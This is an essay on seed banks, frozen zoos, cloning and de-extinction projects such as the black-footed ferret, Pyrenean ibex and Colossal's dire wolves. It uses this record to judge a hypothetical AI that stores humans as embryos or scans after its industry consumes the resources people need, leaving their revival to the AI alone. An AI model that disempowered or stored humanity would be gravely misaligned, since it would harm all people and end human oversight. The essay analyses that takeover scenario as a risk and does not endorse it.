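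The best protection for stored material is a copy somewhere else. San Diego's frozen zoo keeps duplicates of its samples at other sites, according to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*. Many species that survive only in human care have less protection. Smith and colleagues found that most of the animals are in four institutions or fewer. A capable AI could probably make copies and maintain its equipment much better than people do, so accidents at existing stores are weak evidence about how long it would keep anything. The more relevant risk is that the owner changes its mind or loses control of the store.

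### Who owns what is stored

Each store has its own rules about who may take material out. Svalbard's depositors keep control of their boxes, and one genebank withdrew seeds after war forced it out of Syria. The institutions that own the samples at Nature's SAFE can have them removed for research or moved to another store. Outside users can order seeds from a list that Kew publishes.

Before any of this happens, a country can set conditions on the use of its wild plants and animals under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. These rules help prevent foreign companies from profiting from a plant without paying the country it came from. But Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues note that legal limits sometimes stop institutions from sending seeds to one another, which makes it harder to keep duplicates abroad.

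They also argue that clear rules encourage collecting, since about 97% of the partnership's Critically Endangered collections come from countries with an official contact point for collecting requests. That is weak evidence, because most countries (177) have one. Poor records can be as much of an obstacle as strict rules. According to *Integrating Assisted Reproductive Technologies, Biobanking, and Genomic Rescue for Endangered Wildlife*, a sample without information about its origin and permits may be legally unusable, even if its cells are alive.

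All these rules protect institutions and countries. A depositor can ask for its seeds back, and a government can object to how somebody uses them, but nobody has the right to demand that a species be grown again for its own sake. People an AI had stored as embryos or brain scans would be in the same position. They could not ask to be revived, and the AI alone would decide unless it had left other people alive and able to argue for reviving them.

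## How often stored species are brought back

Stored species, like people an AI had stored, can return only if their keepers choose to revive them. Biologists hold seeds or living cells from tens of thousands of wild species and have used them to bring back very few. The number depends on whether bringing a species back means growing one organism from stored material, raising a group that breeds, or using that group to found a wild population.

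### Animals from frozen cells and sperm

Biologists have cloned four kinds of animal from cells in San Diego's Frozen Zoo: the gaur and the banteng, which are wild cattle from southern Asia, Przewalski's horse and the black-footed ferret. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 1,300 species and subspecies stored there. The cloned gaur died of an infection within two days, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016), while the banteng, Jahava, survived and went on display. Two Przewalski's horse foals followed in 2020 and 2023, according to Axios' *How San Diego's Frozen Zoo is saving endangered species* (2025). Both are copies of a stallion whose cells were frozen in 1980. Shor's *Safeguarding Biodiversity and Preserving Hope* explains that his genes were scarce among living horses, so the foals were meant to add variety to the captive herd.

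Work on the black-footed ferret, a North American predator of prairie dogs, has gone furthest. Biologists thought it was extinct in the 1970s, until a ranch dog in Wyoming brought one home. By 1987 they had caught the last 18 known animals, but only seven have descendants in today's population. Willa, a female that died in 1988, was not among them. In WKNO's *Clones of endangered ferrets offer path to recovery, scientists say* (2026), Ryan Phelan of Revive & Restore, a nonprofit involved in cloning the ferrets, says Willa's cells had three times more genetic diversity.

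The first clone of Willa, Elizabeth Ann, was born in 2020 and never bred. Two more, Antonia and Noreen, followed in 2023. Antonia mated with an ordinary male and had three kits in 2024, two of which survived. WyoFile's *Cloning of endangered ferrets moving fast making history* reports that these were the first young produced by a clone of an endangered American species. The next summer, Antonia, her two surviving kits and Noreen produced four litters, with 12 kits in all, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* (2025).

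Willa's line is therefore a breeding group, but it has not reached the wild. Phelan told WKNO that the plan is to release later offspring, because the current animals are too valuable. The government has no plans for now to release the clones or their descendants, according to La Nación's *Una hurona de patas negras murió en 1988*. The few hundred wild ferrets descend from the seven founders through a captive breeding programme that began releasing animals in 1991.

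All four species still had living members when biologists cloned them. Their clones are good evidence that cells can stay usable for 40 years and that a clone can be fertile. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could restore a species from cells alone, because living relatives provided the eggs, carried the pregnancies and, in the ferret's case, mated with a clone.

Births from frozen sperm are harder to count because zoos often treat using it as an ordinary breeding aid. Axios reports that researchers thawed sperm of the endangered sunflower sea star in 2023, fertilised eggs with it and produced dozens of young. Smithsonian biologists have also bred black-footed ferrets with sperm frozen about 20 years earlier. Dairy farmers have routinely used frozen bull semen since the 1950s. The practice is much more common on farms than in conservation, mainly because farmers need new calves every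 year.

### Attempts to revive extinct animals

The Pyrenean ibex, or bucardo, a wild goat from the mountains between Spain and France, is apparently still the only extinct animal anyone has brought to birth. In 1999, biologists froze skin cells from the last one, a female, who died in 2000. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies* (2009) describes how they then tried to clone her using eggs from domestic goats, with Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids as surrogate mothers.

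The team put most of the embryos into surrogates' oviducts when the embryos had three to six cells, and seven of 49 surrogates became pregnant. It grew other embryos for a week before putting them in the womb, and none of those eight surrogates became pregnant. The table combines the numbers from both experiments.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Embryos made | 439 |
| Embryos transferred | 208 |
| Surrogate mothers | 57 |
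| Pregnancies | 7 |
| Births | 1 |
| Animals that lived longer than a few minutes | 0 |

The surrogate gave birth by caesarean section in July 2003. The kid looked normal, but her lungs were defective. In *La clonación para multiplicar animales desaparecidos es el último recurso* (Marcos, 2009), José Folch, who coordinated the project, said that only 1–4% of cloning attempts produce an animal that reaches adulthood. If each transferred embryo counts as an attempt, the project's 208 should have yielded between two and eight adults. The ibex project did worse, but a single project can't show whether the cause was the species, the surrogates or bad luck.

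Even a healthy clone could not have restored the subspecies on its own, because all the cells came from one female. Every clone would have been a genetic copy of her and could have bred only with males of another subspecies.

Australian biologists led by Michael Archer had only dead cells to work with when they tried to revive the gastric-brooding frog, whose females swallowed their eggs and raised the young in their stomachs. The species disappeared from the wild in 1981, and the last captive died two years later. Another biologist had kept some frogs in an ordinary freezer since the 1970s, without the chemicals that protect cells from ice. Archer's team took eggs from a distant relative, the great barred frog, inactivated their nuclei and put in nuclei from the frozen tissue. In 2013 the team announced that some eggs had grown into early embryos, and that the new cells contained DNA from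 the extinct frog. All the embryos died within days, and ten years later the team had not announced a tadpole.

The po'ouli is the other extinct animal with living cells in storage. Biologists knew of only three of these birds in 1997. They caught the last one in September 2004, and it died 78 days later. Nobody has tried to clone it. Colossal's dire wolves do not add to the count, because the company made them from the cells of living grey wolves.

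### Plants from stored seed

Abeli, Dalrymple and colleagues (2019), in *Ex situ collections and their potential for the restoration of extinct plants*, searched the literature and wrote to 174 conservation biologists in 38 countries to find attempts to return lost plants to the wild. They found 13. They counted three as successful because the plants had produced a new generation and the population could sustain itself, and five as partially successful because the plants were alive but had not yet reproduced. Four had failed, and one was too recent to judge.

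Nearly all the plants came from botanic gardens, nurseries or private gardens. Only two attempts used seed from a seed bank, but both succeeded. One restored the jaramago de Alborán, a mustard relative from a small Spanish island, which botanists last saw there in 1974 and began to replant in 1999. The other restored *Erica verticillata*, a South African heath, from banked seed and garden plants.

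The third success was interrupted brome, an English grass that disappeared from the wild in the 1970s and survived because a botanist had kept growing it. It may not count, because Dalrymple, Abeli and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Threats and Ecosystem Intactness*, still listed it as Extinct in the Wild four years after Abeli and colleagues called its return successful. Smith and colleagues count a Hawaiian tree, *Hibiscadelphus giffardianus*, as wild again, but Abeli and colleagues call its return only partially successful because the planted trees had not produced a second generation.

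Plants are difficult to reintroduce even when the species has not disappeared from the wild. In 2011 Sandrine Godefroid and colleagues reviewed reintroductions of 249 plant species, most of which still had wild populations. On average, 52% of the reintroduced plants survived, 19% flowered and 16% produced fruit.

Conservationists rarely use seed banks to restore wild populations. Abeli and colleagues checked a database of European seed banks in 2018 and found that, of 67,620 samples of native plants, people had used 64 (0.09%) to establish or reinforce wild populations. Governments had agreed a target of making 20% of stored collections available for such work, but a sample can be available for decades without anyone asking for it.

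Herbariums, which store pressed, dried plants, are a poor substitute for seed banks. Godefroid's team tested 2,672 seeds from specimens of 26 kinds of plant that had disappeared from Belgium. The specimens were 23 to 158 years old. Eight seeds sprouted, all from one species, and none grew into a healthy seedling. Researchers have had one success in England, where they used seed from old specimens to start a new population of stinking hawksbeard, a plant that still grew in other countries.

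Botanists have since listed 161 extinct plants whose herbarium specimens still contain seeds. They suggest that a plant should count as extinct only when its last seed dies, in a passage quoted in Botany One's *Yew only live twice*. Because there are few seeds to experiment on, Missouri Botanical Garden planned to learn how to germinate living relatives first, according to Discover and Share's *Scientific resurrection bringing extinct plants back from the dead* (2023).

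Some seeds have survived far longer than any seed bank has existed. In 2005 Israeli researchers grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old that archaeologists had found at Masada, a fortress near the Dead Sea. They later planted 32 more ancient seeds from the region, and six sprouted. The researchers pollinated one of the new female trees with pollen from the first palm, and she has borne dates. The date palm species was never in danger, but the old Judean trees had vanished. Russian scientists have grown a small flowering plant from fruit tissue preserved in Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years.

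| Stored material | Grew at least one live organism | Raised a breeding group | Founded a wild population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cells of living animals (San Diego) | 4 species | 1 (black-footed ferret) | 0 |
| Frozen cells or tissue of extinct animals | 1, which died within minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Banked seed of plants lost from the wild | At least 2 species | At least 2 | 2 |

The numbers in the table are small, but the difference between seeds and cells is what we would expect from their biology. Seeds need no surrogate, and a batch already contains many different individuals, usually of both sexes.

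### Crops come out of storage every day

Crop seed is routinely taken out of storage. The genebanks of CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, send about 100,000 samples a year to breeders, researchers and farmers. European seed banks for wild plants, by contrast, had recorded 64 uses of their seed in the wild over their whole history.

One of those centres, ICARDA, also made the first withdrawal from the Svalbard vault. ICARDA works on farming in dry regions, and its main genebank, at Tel Hadya near Aleppo in Syria, held wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and their wild relatives. Staff had sent copies of most of the collection to Svalbard before the civil war cut them off from the genebank. In 2015 ICARDA withdrew about 38,000 samples, which it sowed in Lebanon and Morocco to produce fresh seed. It began sending new copies back to Svalbard in 2017 and made further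 withdrawals that year and in 2019.

Storage worked here because almost everything else was already in place. ICARDA owned the seed and had fields, trained staff and money, and breeders were waiting for the samples. It did not have to recreate a habitat, because a wheat field is easy to make. A backup can work when an organised group wants the contents and has somewhere to put them, but few wild species have such a group or such a place.

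### Species that survive only in human care

Species that are Extinct in the Wild offer a larger sample. They also have better odds of being brought back, because most survive as whole plants and animals and don't have to be grown from a frozen cell or an old seed, which is the hardest step. Smith and colleagues searched for every species that had survived only in human care at some point since 1950 and found 95. By 2022, 12 had wild populations again, 11 had died out completely, and 72 were still confined to zoos, aquariums, gardens and seed banks.

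The 12 species that returned include the European bison, the California condor, the Arabian oryx, the red wolf and Przewalski's horse. Ten are animals and two are plants. As far as the records show, only the jaramago de Alborán came from a seed bank. Conservationists restored the others from living collections.

Keepers lost the 11 species in several ways. Disease killed the last captive *Aylacostoma stigmaticum* snails in 2011. The last wild St Helena olive died nine years before fungal infections killed the remaining seedlings and cuttings. Five species of *Partula* snail died out in captivity between 1991 and 2015. The Catarina pupfish, a small fish from a single Mexican spring, lived in several collections, and Smith and colleagues think its keepers were slow to notice its decline because no one was monitoring the collections as a whole.

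Conservationists were keeping most of the 72 species still in care alive. They had tried releasing 22 of the 33 animals but only 9 of the 39 plants. They had never tried to return the other 41 species, more than half of the total, though for some of these release would be pointless for now.

Many captive populations are also small. Of the 30 animal species with usable data, half had fewer than 500 individuals. Geneticists often recommend an "effective" population of at least 500, meaning 500 animals that contribute equally to the next generation. Captive animals don't breed equally, and the effective number averages only about 26% of the total. A zoo population therefore needs about 1,900 animals (500/0.26) to meet the recommendation, and 80% of the species fall short.

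Counting only species officially classed as wild understates what keepers have achieved. More than 9,000 Père David's deer now live in China after more than 35 years of reintroduction, but some herds depend on people more than others, and the Red List still classed the species as Extinct in the Wild when Smith and colleagues wrote.

### Why so few species return

The place a species came from has often changed or disappeared. Dalrymple and colleagues rated how intact the home regions of Extinct in the Wild species are. By a count of their list, about 50 of the 79 species with a rating came only from regions in the lowest class. They also divide the causes of loss by how far people can deal with them. Managers have reduced the threats to Père David's deer enough for it to return. The scimitar-horned oryx, an antelope of the Sahara's edge, needs much more work on the ground. The Guam kingfisher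 can't live on Guam because an introduced tree snake there eats birds. Dalrymple and colleagues see no suitable site at present for the banded allotoca, a Mexican fish, inside or outside its old range. Nobody recorded where seven species of *Brugmansia*, a group of South American shrubs, once grew wild.

Conservationists can sometimes release a species outside its original range. They released the blue-tailed skink of Christmas Island on the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and in 2024 they released some Guam kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres from Guam. They have returned ten species of *Partula* snail to the Society Islands, where an introduced flatworm now eats them.

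People who live in or use a habitat also have a say in whether a species returns to it. The brome of the Ardennes, a Belgian grass, grew in fields of spelt, an old kind of wheat that few farmers still plant. In 2010 Godefroid and colleagues reported that most of the farmers they surveyed opposed bringing it back, but Meise Botanic Garden near Brussels has since announced a successful reintroduction.

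Having few founders is less of an obstacle than it seems. Geneticists recommend starting a captive population with at least 30 to 50 individuals, and most captive populations with good records started with fewer. But nine of the ten animal species that returned to the wild descend from fewer than 30 founders, according to figures from Smith and colleagues. The European bison had 12, the black-footed ferret seven and the tequila splitfin, a Mexican fish, at most six. Inbreeding may still do damage later, and the failures include species with only one or two survivors. At least six of the plant species still in care descend from a single plant.

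Cloning also requires finding a surrogate. The ibex had close living relatives that could carry it, but 57 surrogates produced only one birth. Many species have no suitable relative. Ben Novak of Revive & Restore also points out in La Nación that many endangered species have no preserved tissue to clone.

Seed collections are often too small to found a population. Kew treats 500 seeds as the minimum for re-establishing a plant in the wild. If 75% of them sprouted and every seedling reached the field, 375 would be planted. At the average rate in Godefroid's review, 16% of those, or 60 plants, would produce fruit. Most banked collections of Critically Endangered plants are smaller than Kew's standard, so a single bad season could make the attempt fail.

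Restoring a whole habitat takes far more seed than that, as the Australian botanists David Merritt and Kingsley Dixon argued in *Restoration seed banks: a matter of scale* (2011). Conservation banks keep small samples of many species, while sowing damaged land takes tonnes of seed. Merritt and Dixon proposed a different kind of bank, with farms to grow wild seed in bulk. A conventional bank can still supply the first few plants for such a farm, but somebody has to pay for the years of growing before there is enough seed to sow.

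According to *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026), the number of species under the US Endangered Species Act has risen by 300% since 1985, and federal funding has not kept up. Plants get less attention than animals, which probably explains part of the gap in releases.

Zoos often fail to coordinate breeding even when they already have the animals, the cages and a plan. North American zoos issue recommendations on which animals to move and which to pair, but a study that Smith and colleagues cite found that they carried out 57% of the moves and only 20% of the pairings. Animals do not always cooperate, and moves can be expensive, but the low rates also fit Greenblatt's observation that organisations do small side tasks badly.

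### Which species belong in the count

Four clones from 1,300 kinds of animal is a very low rate, but it is a poor measure of whether storage works, because most of the animals in San Diego's freezers still exist and nobody needs to revive them. A better measure would count only the stored species that have since been lost, just as one would judge a fire insurance policy by looking at the people whose houses burned down.

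The data allow a rough estimate for seeds. Two plants have returned to the wild from banked seed, or 0.004% of the nearly 53,000 kinds of plant in Kew's partnership. But seed banks hold only 11 of the 39 plants that are Extinct in the Wild. Adding the two that have returned gives 13 plants that vanished from the wild and had seed in a bank, so the rate among plants that needed reviving is 15%. This is about 4,000 times the first rate because it leaves out plants that did not need reviving.

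| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of animal in the Frozen Zoo that biologists have cloned | 4 of about 1,300 | 0.3% |
| Extinct animals with living cells in store that now have a living clone | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Plants that returned from banked seed, against all plants in Kew's partnership | 2 against 52,874 | 0.004% |
| Plants lost from the wild, with seed in a bank, that returned from it | 2 of about 13 | 15% |
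| Species confined to human care since 1950 that are wild again | 12 of 95 | 13% |

The narrower rates are uncertain. One more success or failure would greatly change the rate for extinct animals, and the 13 plants may leave out others whose stored seed has been forgotten. Smith and colleagues also found that the Red List typically takes 11 years after the last sighting to class a species as Extinct in the Wild. Another 58 species, 46 of them plants, are listed as "possibly" extinct in the wild. Adding those with banked seed would lower the 15%.

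A defender of storage could reply that most of these cases are still undecided, because seeds can stay viable for decades and a species not revived by 2026 may return in 2100. Of the 95 species that came to depend on human care, only 23 have reached an outcome, and 12 of those are wild again. By that count, storage and captivity succeed about half the time.

The dates give some reason to doubt that waiting helps. For the 12 species that returned, conservationists began releases between one and 28 years after the last wild record, and within five years for half of them. Père David's deer waited more than 80 years and flourished, though it is still not officially wild. The Socorro dove has been in captivity for about a century, or some 37 generations, without a successful return. Species that are easy to release go first, so the pattern does not prove that delay does harm. But while they wait,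 animals in living collections adapt to captivity and lose genetic variety, and other species fill their old habitat. Frozen cells and dry seeds avoid the first two problems but not the third.

If an AI stored people and let the living ones die, humanity would join the narrower group of species that have been both stored and lost. The rate of return for that group is higher than the pessimists' comparison of freezers with wild populations suggests, but still low. Some of the obstacles would probably matter less to a very capable AI, which might make the eggs and wombs that biologists now get from animals such as goats. The 41 species that nobody has tried to return are more worrying, because most of them survive as whole plants or animals and need no new technology to grow. They lack a place to live that people are willing and able to restore, and often an organisation responsible for returning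 them. If an AI's industry had used up the land, air and sunlight that people need, the AI would have to give some of that back before it could revive anyone outside an enclosure.

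## Whether the revived organism is the lost species

A cloned black-footed ferret is a black-footed ferret, and a heath grown from banked seed is the same species that vanished from the wild. Biologists disagree much more about animals made without any living cells of the lost species. In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, though it had only fossil DNA from the species. Whether it succeeded depends partly on how much the new animals share with dire wolves and partly on what a species is.

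### The dire wolf project

Dire wolves were large North American predators that died out about 12,900 years ago. *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf* (Gedman, Pirovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Colossal's scientists and academic partners recovered DNA from two fossils, an incisor about 13,000 years old from a pit in Ohio and a skull at least 72,000 years old (give or take 14,000) from the shore of an Idaho reservoir. Earlier researchers had read each position in the same two animals' genomes only 0.2 or 0.3 times on average. The new work reached 3.4 times for the tooth and 12.8 times for the skull. Only 6% of the tooth's genome was covered more than five times, compared with 82% of the skull's, so the reconstruction relies mostly on one animal.

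Old DNA survives as short, damaged fragments, which laboratories put in place by matching them to the genome of a living relative. Fragments that differ too much from that genome can't be matched and are left out, so the reconstructed genome looks more like the relative's than the extinct animal's really did. Gedman and colleagues reduced this bias by starting with a Greenland wolf's genome, replacing its letters wherever the dire wolf's differed, and matching the fragments again to the corrected version. After six rounds they had made 14,569,091 changes, nearly 13.7 million of them to single letters. About 17% of the finished genome was still blank.

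Colossal then made 20 edits to 14 genes in cells grown from grey wolf blood. According to NPR (2025), 15 of the edits copied exact dire wolf variants. Shapiro, Colossal's chief science officer, has said the other five were changes already known to give grey wolves pale coats. The company put the nuclei of the edited cells into grey wolf eggs and implanted the resulting embryos in domestic dogs, which gave birth to three white pups, Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi.

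The 15 copied variants are about one in a million of the differences that Gedman and colleagues counted. For comparison, people and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. Counting every difference exaggerates the gap in one respect, because most differences between related animals probably have no effect, and some vary from one wolf to the next. Nobody has worked out which of the dire wolf's differences mattered, so nobody knows how many edits would have been enough.

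Percentages make dire wolves and grey wolves sound closer than a count of their genetic differences does. Scientific American reported Colossal's figure that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA. Nic Rawlence, who studies ancient DNA at the University of Otago, calculated that this still leaves 12,235,000 differences, as Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports. The preprint gives a similarity of 99.94%, but that figure counts only transversions, a class of single-letter change that damage to old DNA rarely produces.

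The grey wolf may not even be an especially close relative of the dire wolf. *Dire wolves were the last of an ancient New World canid lineage* (2021) put the split between dire wolves and living canids at around 5.7 million years ago. Gedman and colleagues now put it at about 4.5 million, with a wide margin of error. They think dire wolves got about two-thirds of their ancestry from a sister group to grey wolves, coyotes and dholes (wild dogs of Asia), and the rest from a lineage near the base of the canid family tree. If so, a coyote is as closely related to a dire wolf as a grey wolf is, though a grey wolf looks more like one.

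### What the company claims and how biologists replied

On its website, Colossal calls the pups "the world's first functionally de-extincted animals". Shapiro has defended the name by arguing that the animals look like dire wolves and have the key traits the company found in the genome. Biologists call this the morphological species concept, which sorts organisms by their form. The more familiar biological species concept groups organisms that can breed and have fertile offspring together. Nobody can test whether the pups could breed with dire wolves, but they could presumably breed with grey wolves, which would make them grey wolves by that standard.

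Shapiro told New Scientist in 2025 that "our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned", and that Colossal had said so from the start. When Live Science asked Colossal about this, a spokesperson repeated that the company had brought back the dire wolf, and added that species are a human construct and that other scientists may call the animals what they like. Before she joined Colossal, Shapiro (2016) wrote that it might never be possible to create an identical living copy of an extinct species.

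Independent biologists mostly praised the technique but rejected the name "dire wolf". Vincent Lynch, of the University at Buffalo, told NPR that the animal is a cloned grey wolf with some mutations that make it superficially resemble a dire wolf. The geneticist Höglund (2025), in *How to clone a Dire Wolf?*, called the work impressive but said it had not produced a dire wolf. Philip Seddon, a zoologist at Otago, preferred the term "GMO wolves" in comments published by the Science Media Centre.

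The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which advises the International Union for Conservation of Nature on wolves, foxes and wild dogs, went further in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) and denied that the pups were even proxies for dire wolves. It argued that there was no evidence that the pups differed in form from grey wolves and resembled dire wolves, and that knowledge of the dire wolf's form, behaviour and ecology is limited because the animal is extinct.

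Colossal could answer the first objection by measuring the adults. It has said that the pups have broader heads, stronger shoulders and larger teeth than ordinary grey wolves, and expects them to reach about 68 kilograms. But Gedman and colleagues estimate that dire wolves weighed 60 to 68 kilograms, about as much as the largest living grey wolves, and some grey wolves are white, so size and colour alone would prove little. The second objection is harder to answer, and it would count against a proxy for almost any animal that died out before naturalists could observe it. By early 2026 Colossal still had no peer-reviewed publication on the project, according to *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals*.

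The company's other programmes use the same general method. *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, a 2026 review, lists programmes for the woolly mammoth, the thylacine, the dodo and the South Island giant moa, a tall, flightless New Zealand bird. Colossal announced the moa project in July 2025 with the film director Peter Jackson and the Ngāi Tahu Research Centre. It plans to edit cells from living relatives, including the Asian elephant for the mammoth, the fat-tailed dunnart (a mouse-sized marsupial) for the thylacine and the Nicobar pigeon for the dodo.

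The review places these programmes on a scale that begins with restoring selected traits. It puts the dire wolf at that end because Colossal chose edits for visible resemblance and did not try to reproduce the whole genome. The review describes the mammoth programme as an attempt at a hybrid. More edits would bring the animal closer to the mammoth genome, but it would still begin life as an edited elephant.

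The yolk interferes with cloning in birds, so a laboratory can instead edit the cells that will become sperm and eggs and place them in the reproductive organs of a living bird of another species. That bird looks ordinary but can produce eggs or sperm with the edited genes. Breeders would then mate a male and a female treated this way to get a chick that inherits the edited genome from both parents.

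### What an exact copy of the nucleus leaves out

Cloning from an intact nucleus of the extinct animal, as the ibex team did, requires no gene editing. The clone would have the original's nuclear genes but would still differ from it. The IUCN Species Survival Commission's *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016) list several reasons why no current method gives a faithful replica.

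A clone gets its mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food, from the egg, because they lie outside the nucleus. They have their own small genome, with 37 genes in mammals. The ibex kid therefore had a domestic goat's mitochondria, and the cloned black-footed ferrets have a domestic ferret's. Mitochondria normally pass only from mother to young, so breeders can get rid of the domestic ferret's mitochondria by mating a clone's sons with ordinary black-footed ferret females. An extinct species has no females left for this, so every clone would need a related species' egg, and that species' mitochondria would stay in the population.

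The egg must also reset the nucleus. Chemical tags on DNA help determine which genes a cell uses. The tags in a skin cell are suited to skin, so the egg has to clear most of them before an embryo can develop. Mistakes at this stage are probably one reason many clones die in the womb or have defects such as those in the ibex kid's lungs.

The surrogate mother also introduces differences between the revived animal and the lost species. Her hormones and the food she supplies affect the fetus, and the newborn gets many of its gut microbes from her. For some animals, getting the wrong microbes could be fatal. A young koala eats a special form of its mother's droppings, which supplies microbes that help it digest eucalyptus leaves, and a surrogate that did not eat eucalyptus would not have those microbes.

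These losses vary with the material in store. The table assumes that no member of the species is alive outside the store.

| Stored material | Nuclear genes | Mitochondria | Where the embryo develops | Older members to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banked seed | The lost species' | The lost species' | On its own parent plant, before storage | Not needed |
| Frozen embryo | The lost species' | The lost species' | Mostly in a relative's womb | None |
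| Frozen body cell | The lost species' | A relative's | In a relative's womb | None |
| DNA only | A relative's, with some edits | A relative's | In a relative's womb | None |

A plant grown from seed comes back nearly complete, though it may lack the soil fungi its species grew with. A mammal grown from a frozen embryo has all its genes but no parents of its own kind to raise it.

### Behaviour that a species has to learn

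Animals inherit only part of what they know through their genes. Many birds and mammals learn calls, routes, foods and dangers from older members of their species, and a gap of one generation can be enough to lose this knowledge.

The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, disappeared from the wild in 2002 and survives through captive breeding. In 2017 Ann Tanimoto and colleagues compared recordings of wild pairs from the 1990s with recordings of captive birds. The captive birds had about as many kinds of call, but they gave fewer alarm calls and had apparently lost the calls that wild pairs used to announce their territories. Before releasing young crows, keepers trained them to fear the Hawaiian hawk. Conservationists released 30 birds from 2016 onwards, but hawks killed many, and in 2020 the project brought the last five back into captivity. Crows that give fewer alarm calls are less able to warn each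 other of danger, but nobody knows how much the change in calls contributed to the deaths.

In a 2013 study, Thomas Mueller and colleagues measured how older whooping cranes affected their group's migration. Conservationists had bred the cranes in captivity and led them on their first migration behind small aircraft, because there were no experienced cranes to follow. The birds made later journeys without the aircraft. Over eight years of records, groups with older birds kept closer to a straight course, and seven years of extra experience improved accuracy by 38%. Genetic relatedness within a group made no difference to how well the cranes flew, which suggests that they learned the route from their elders.

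The crows changed even though captive birds had lived together continuously. A mammal or bird revived after the last member of its species had died would have no elders. Its keepers could teach it only what earlier observers had recorded, which for a dire wolf would be almost nothing.

### Species as lineages

Many philosophers of biology think that even a perfect copy would not be the lost species, because they regard a species as a historical thing, like a family. David Hull argued in 1978 that an organism belongs to a species because it descends from other members, so animals identical to an extinct pterodactyl would be a new species if they evolved from other ancestors. Chemical elements are different, since any atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it came from. On Hull's view, a three-legged albino tiger is still a tiger because of its ancestry, although it lacks traits that most tigers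 have.

Davinack and Daniels (2026) apply this view to the dire wolf in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*. They call Colossal's mistake "lineage–genome conflation", meaning that it treats a reconstructed genome as if it were the line of ancestors and descendants that once had it. The pups' cells all descend from a grey wolf's cells, and copying variants from a dire wolf does not give the pups dire wolf ancestors.

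They also argue that one genome is a poor sample of a species. Populations in different places differ in how common each genetic variant is, and past migrations and population crashes leave traces in those patterns. Biologists can sometimes infer the patterns from enough old specimens, but making a few animals with the right variants would not restore the original population. This second argument is about how much a project recovers, so a laboratory with hundreds of well-preserved specimens could partly answer it, but more specimens would not answer the argument from descent.

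Davinack and Daniels deny that their strict rule would also exclude small captive populations or animals moved to a new place. The last surviving member of a species still belongs to it because it descends from the others, and a population that moves to a different habitat still belongs for the same reason. Their rule excludes animals that come from another line.

### Species as kinds that can recur

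The rival view treats a species as a kind that can regain members after dying out, as long as the new organisms have the right properties. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, gave an example in 1984 that makes this view more plausible. Some whiptail lizards are all-female species that began when two other species interbred. Kitcher thought that if such a species died out and the same two parent species later produced the same hybrid, biologists would have good reason to say the species had returned. Defenders of the lineage view can reply that the second population is a separate species that looks the same.

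Anyone who takes the kind view has to say which properties count. Colossal's list is short. *Reviving the Dire Wolf?* quotes Colossal's lead researcher as saying that its animals "have the key traits that make that lineage of organisms distinct". If a few visible traits are enough, a grey wolf with 20 edits could qualify. If the list included most of the genome, or the way the animal hunted and lived, the pups would fail, as they do on the lineage view. Critics of the dire wolf claim therefore only need to reject a definition under which a few visible traits are enough, without settling what a species is.

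Some philosophers doubt that metaphysics can settle whether a revived organism belongs to the lost species. In 2018 Matthew Slater and Hayley Clatterbuck examined the usual reasons for calling de-extinction impossible and found them inconclusive at best. They recommended a pragmatic approach that leaves the possibility open. Biologists already use different species concepts for different purposes, so it would be odd if only one of those concepts could determine whether a species had come back.

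Christopher Lean argued in 2020 that it often doesn't matter whether a revived organism belongs to the lost species. He rejected several arguments that the animals a de-extinction project produces ought to belong to the extinct species. On his account, these projects all use the remains of extinct species as a resource, and their results can be valuable whatever name biologists give them. This is persuasive when the point is to have a large grazing animal on the tundra, because the grass and the other animals respond to what the grazer does, whatever its ancestry. It is much less persuasive if somebody wants the species back for its own sake.

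### Whether a stored species was ever gone

Frozen cells and seeds complicate both views. If an embryo from the lost species is alive in a freezer, an animal born from it descends from earlier members in the ordinary way, only later than usual. In a 2017 paper, Helena Siipi and Leonard Finkelman separated this case from true resurrection and called it "non-extinction", because the new animals belong to the original species, which never died out. On their account, the species becomes extinct only when the last viable material dies.

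Davinack and Daniels accept part of this. They describe frozen embryos as preserved stages of the lineage and compare growing one to delayed reproduction. The case for a clone made from a body cell is weaker, because someone had to build its embryo with another animal's egg, but the clone is still much closer to the lost population than a gene-edited relative is. They leave open whether a species is extinct while viable cells or embryos remain.

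However, stored cells do not breed, evolve or meet other members of their species, so they lack much of what makes a species alive. Cells from a single animal, as in the ibex's case, could not found a population. A jar of seeds from 50 parent plants has a stronger claim to being a living species, because the seeds could grow into a breeding population.

The Red List now follows roughly this reasoning for plants. Dalrymple (2019), in *Extinct, or 'just' extinct in the wild?*, explains that a plant surviving only in a botanic garden used to count as Extinct in the Wild, but one surviving only as banked seed could count as Extinct. She and Thomas Abeli called for a change, and the Red List's committee added a clause to its guidelines in August 2019. Assessors may now use Extinct in the Wild for a plant or fungus that survives only as viable seeds or spores, if the storage is adequate and there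 are effective methods for raising the seeds or spores into organisms that can reproduce and help the species recover where it once lived.

Judging adequacy is difficult, and Dalrymple suggests the standards of Kew's Millennium Seed Bank Partnership as a minimum. Under the condition about methods, if two plants each survive as a jar of healthy seeds but botanists know how to grow only one of them, only that one qualifies. The other could move out of the Extinct category once somebody learned how to make its seeds sprout, even though the seeds themselves had not changed.

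The clause covers plants and fungi but does not mention animals, and the po'ouli is still listed as Extinct despite its stored cells. Treating animals differently makes sense for now, because nobody has turned a bird's skin cell into a bird.

### The IUCN's standard for proxies

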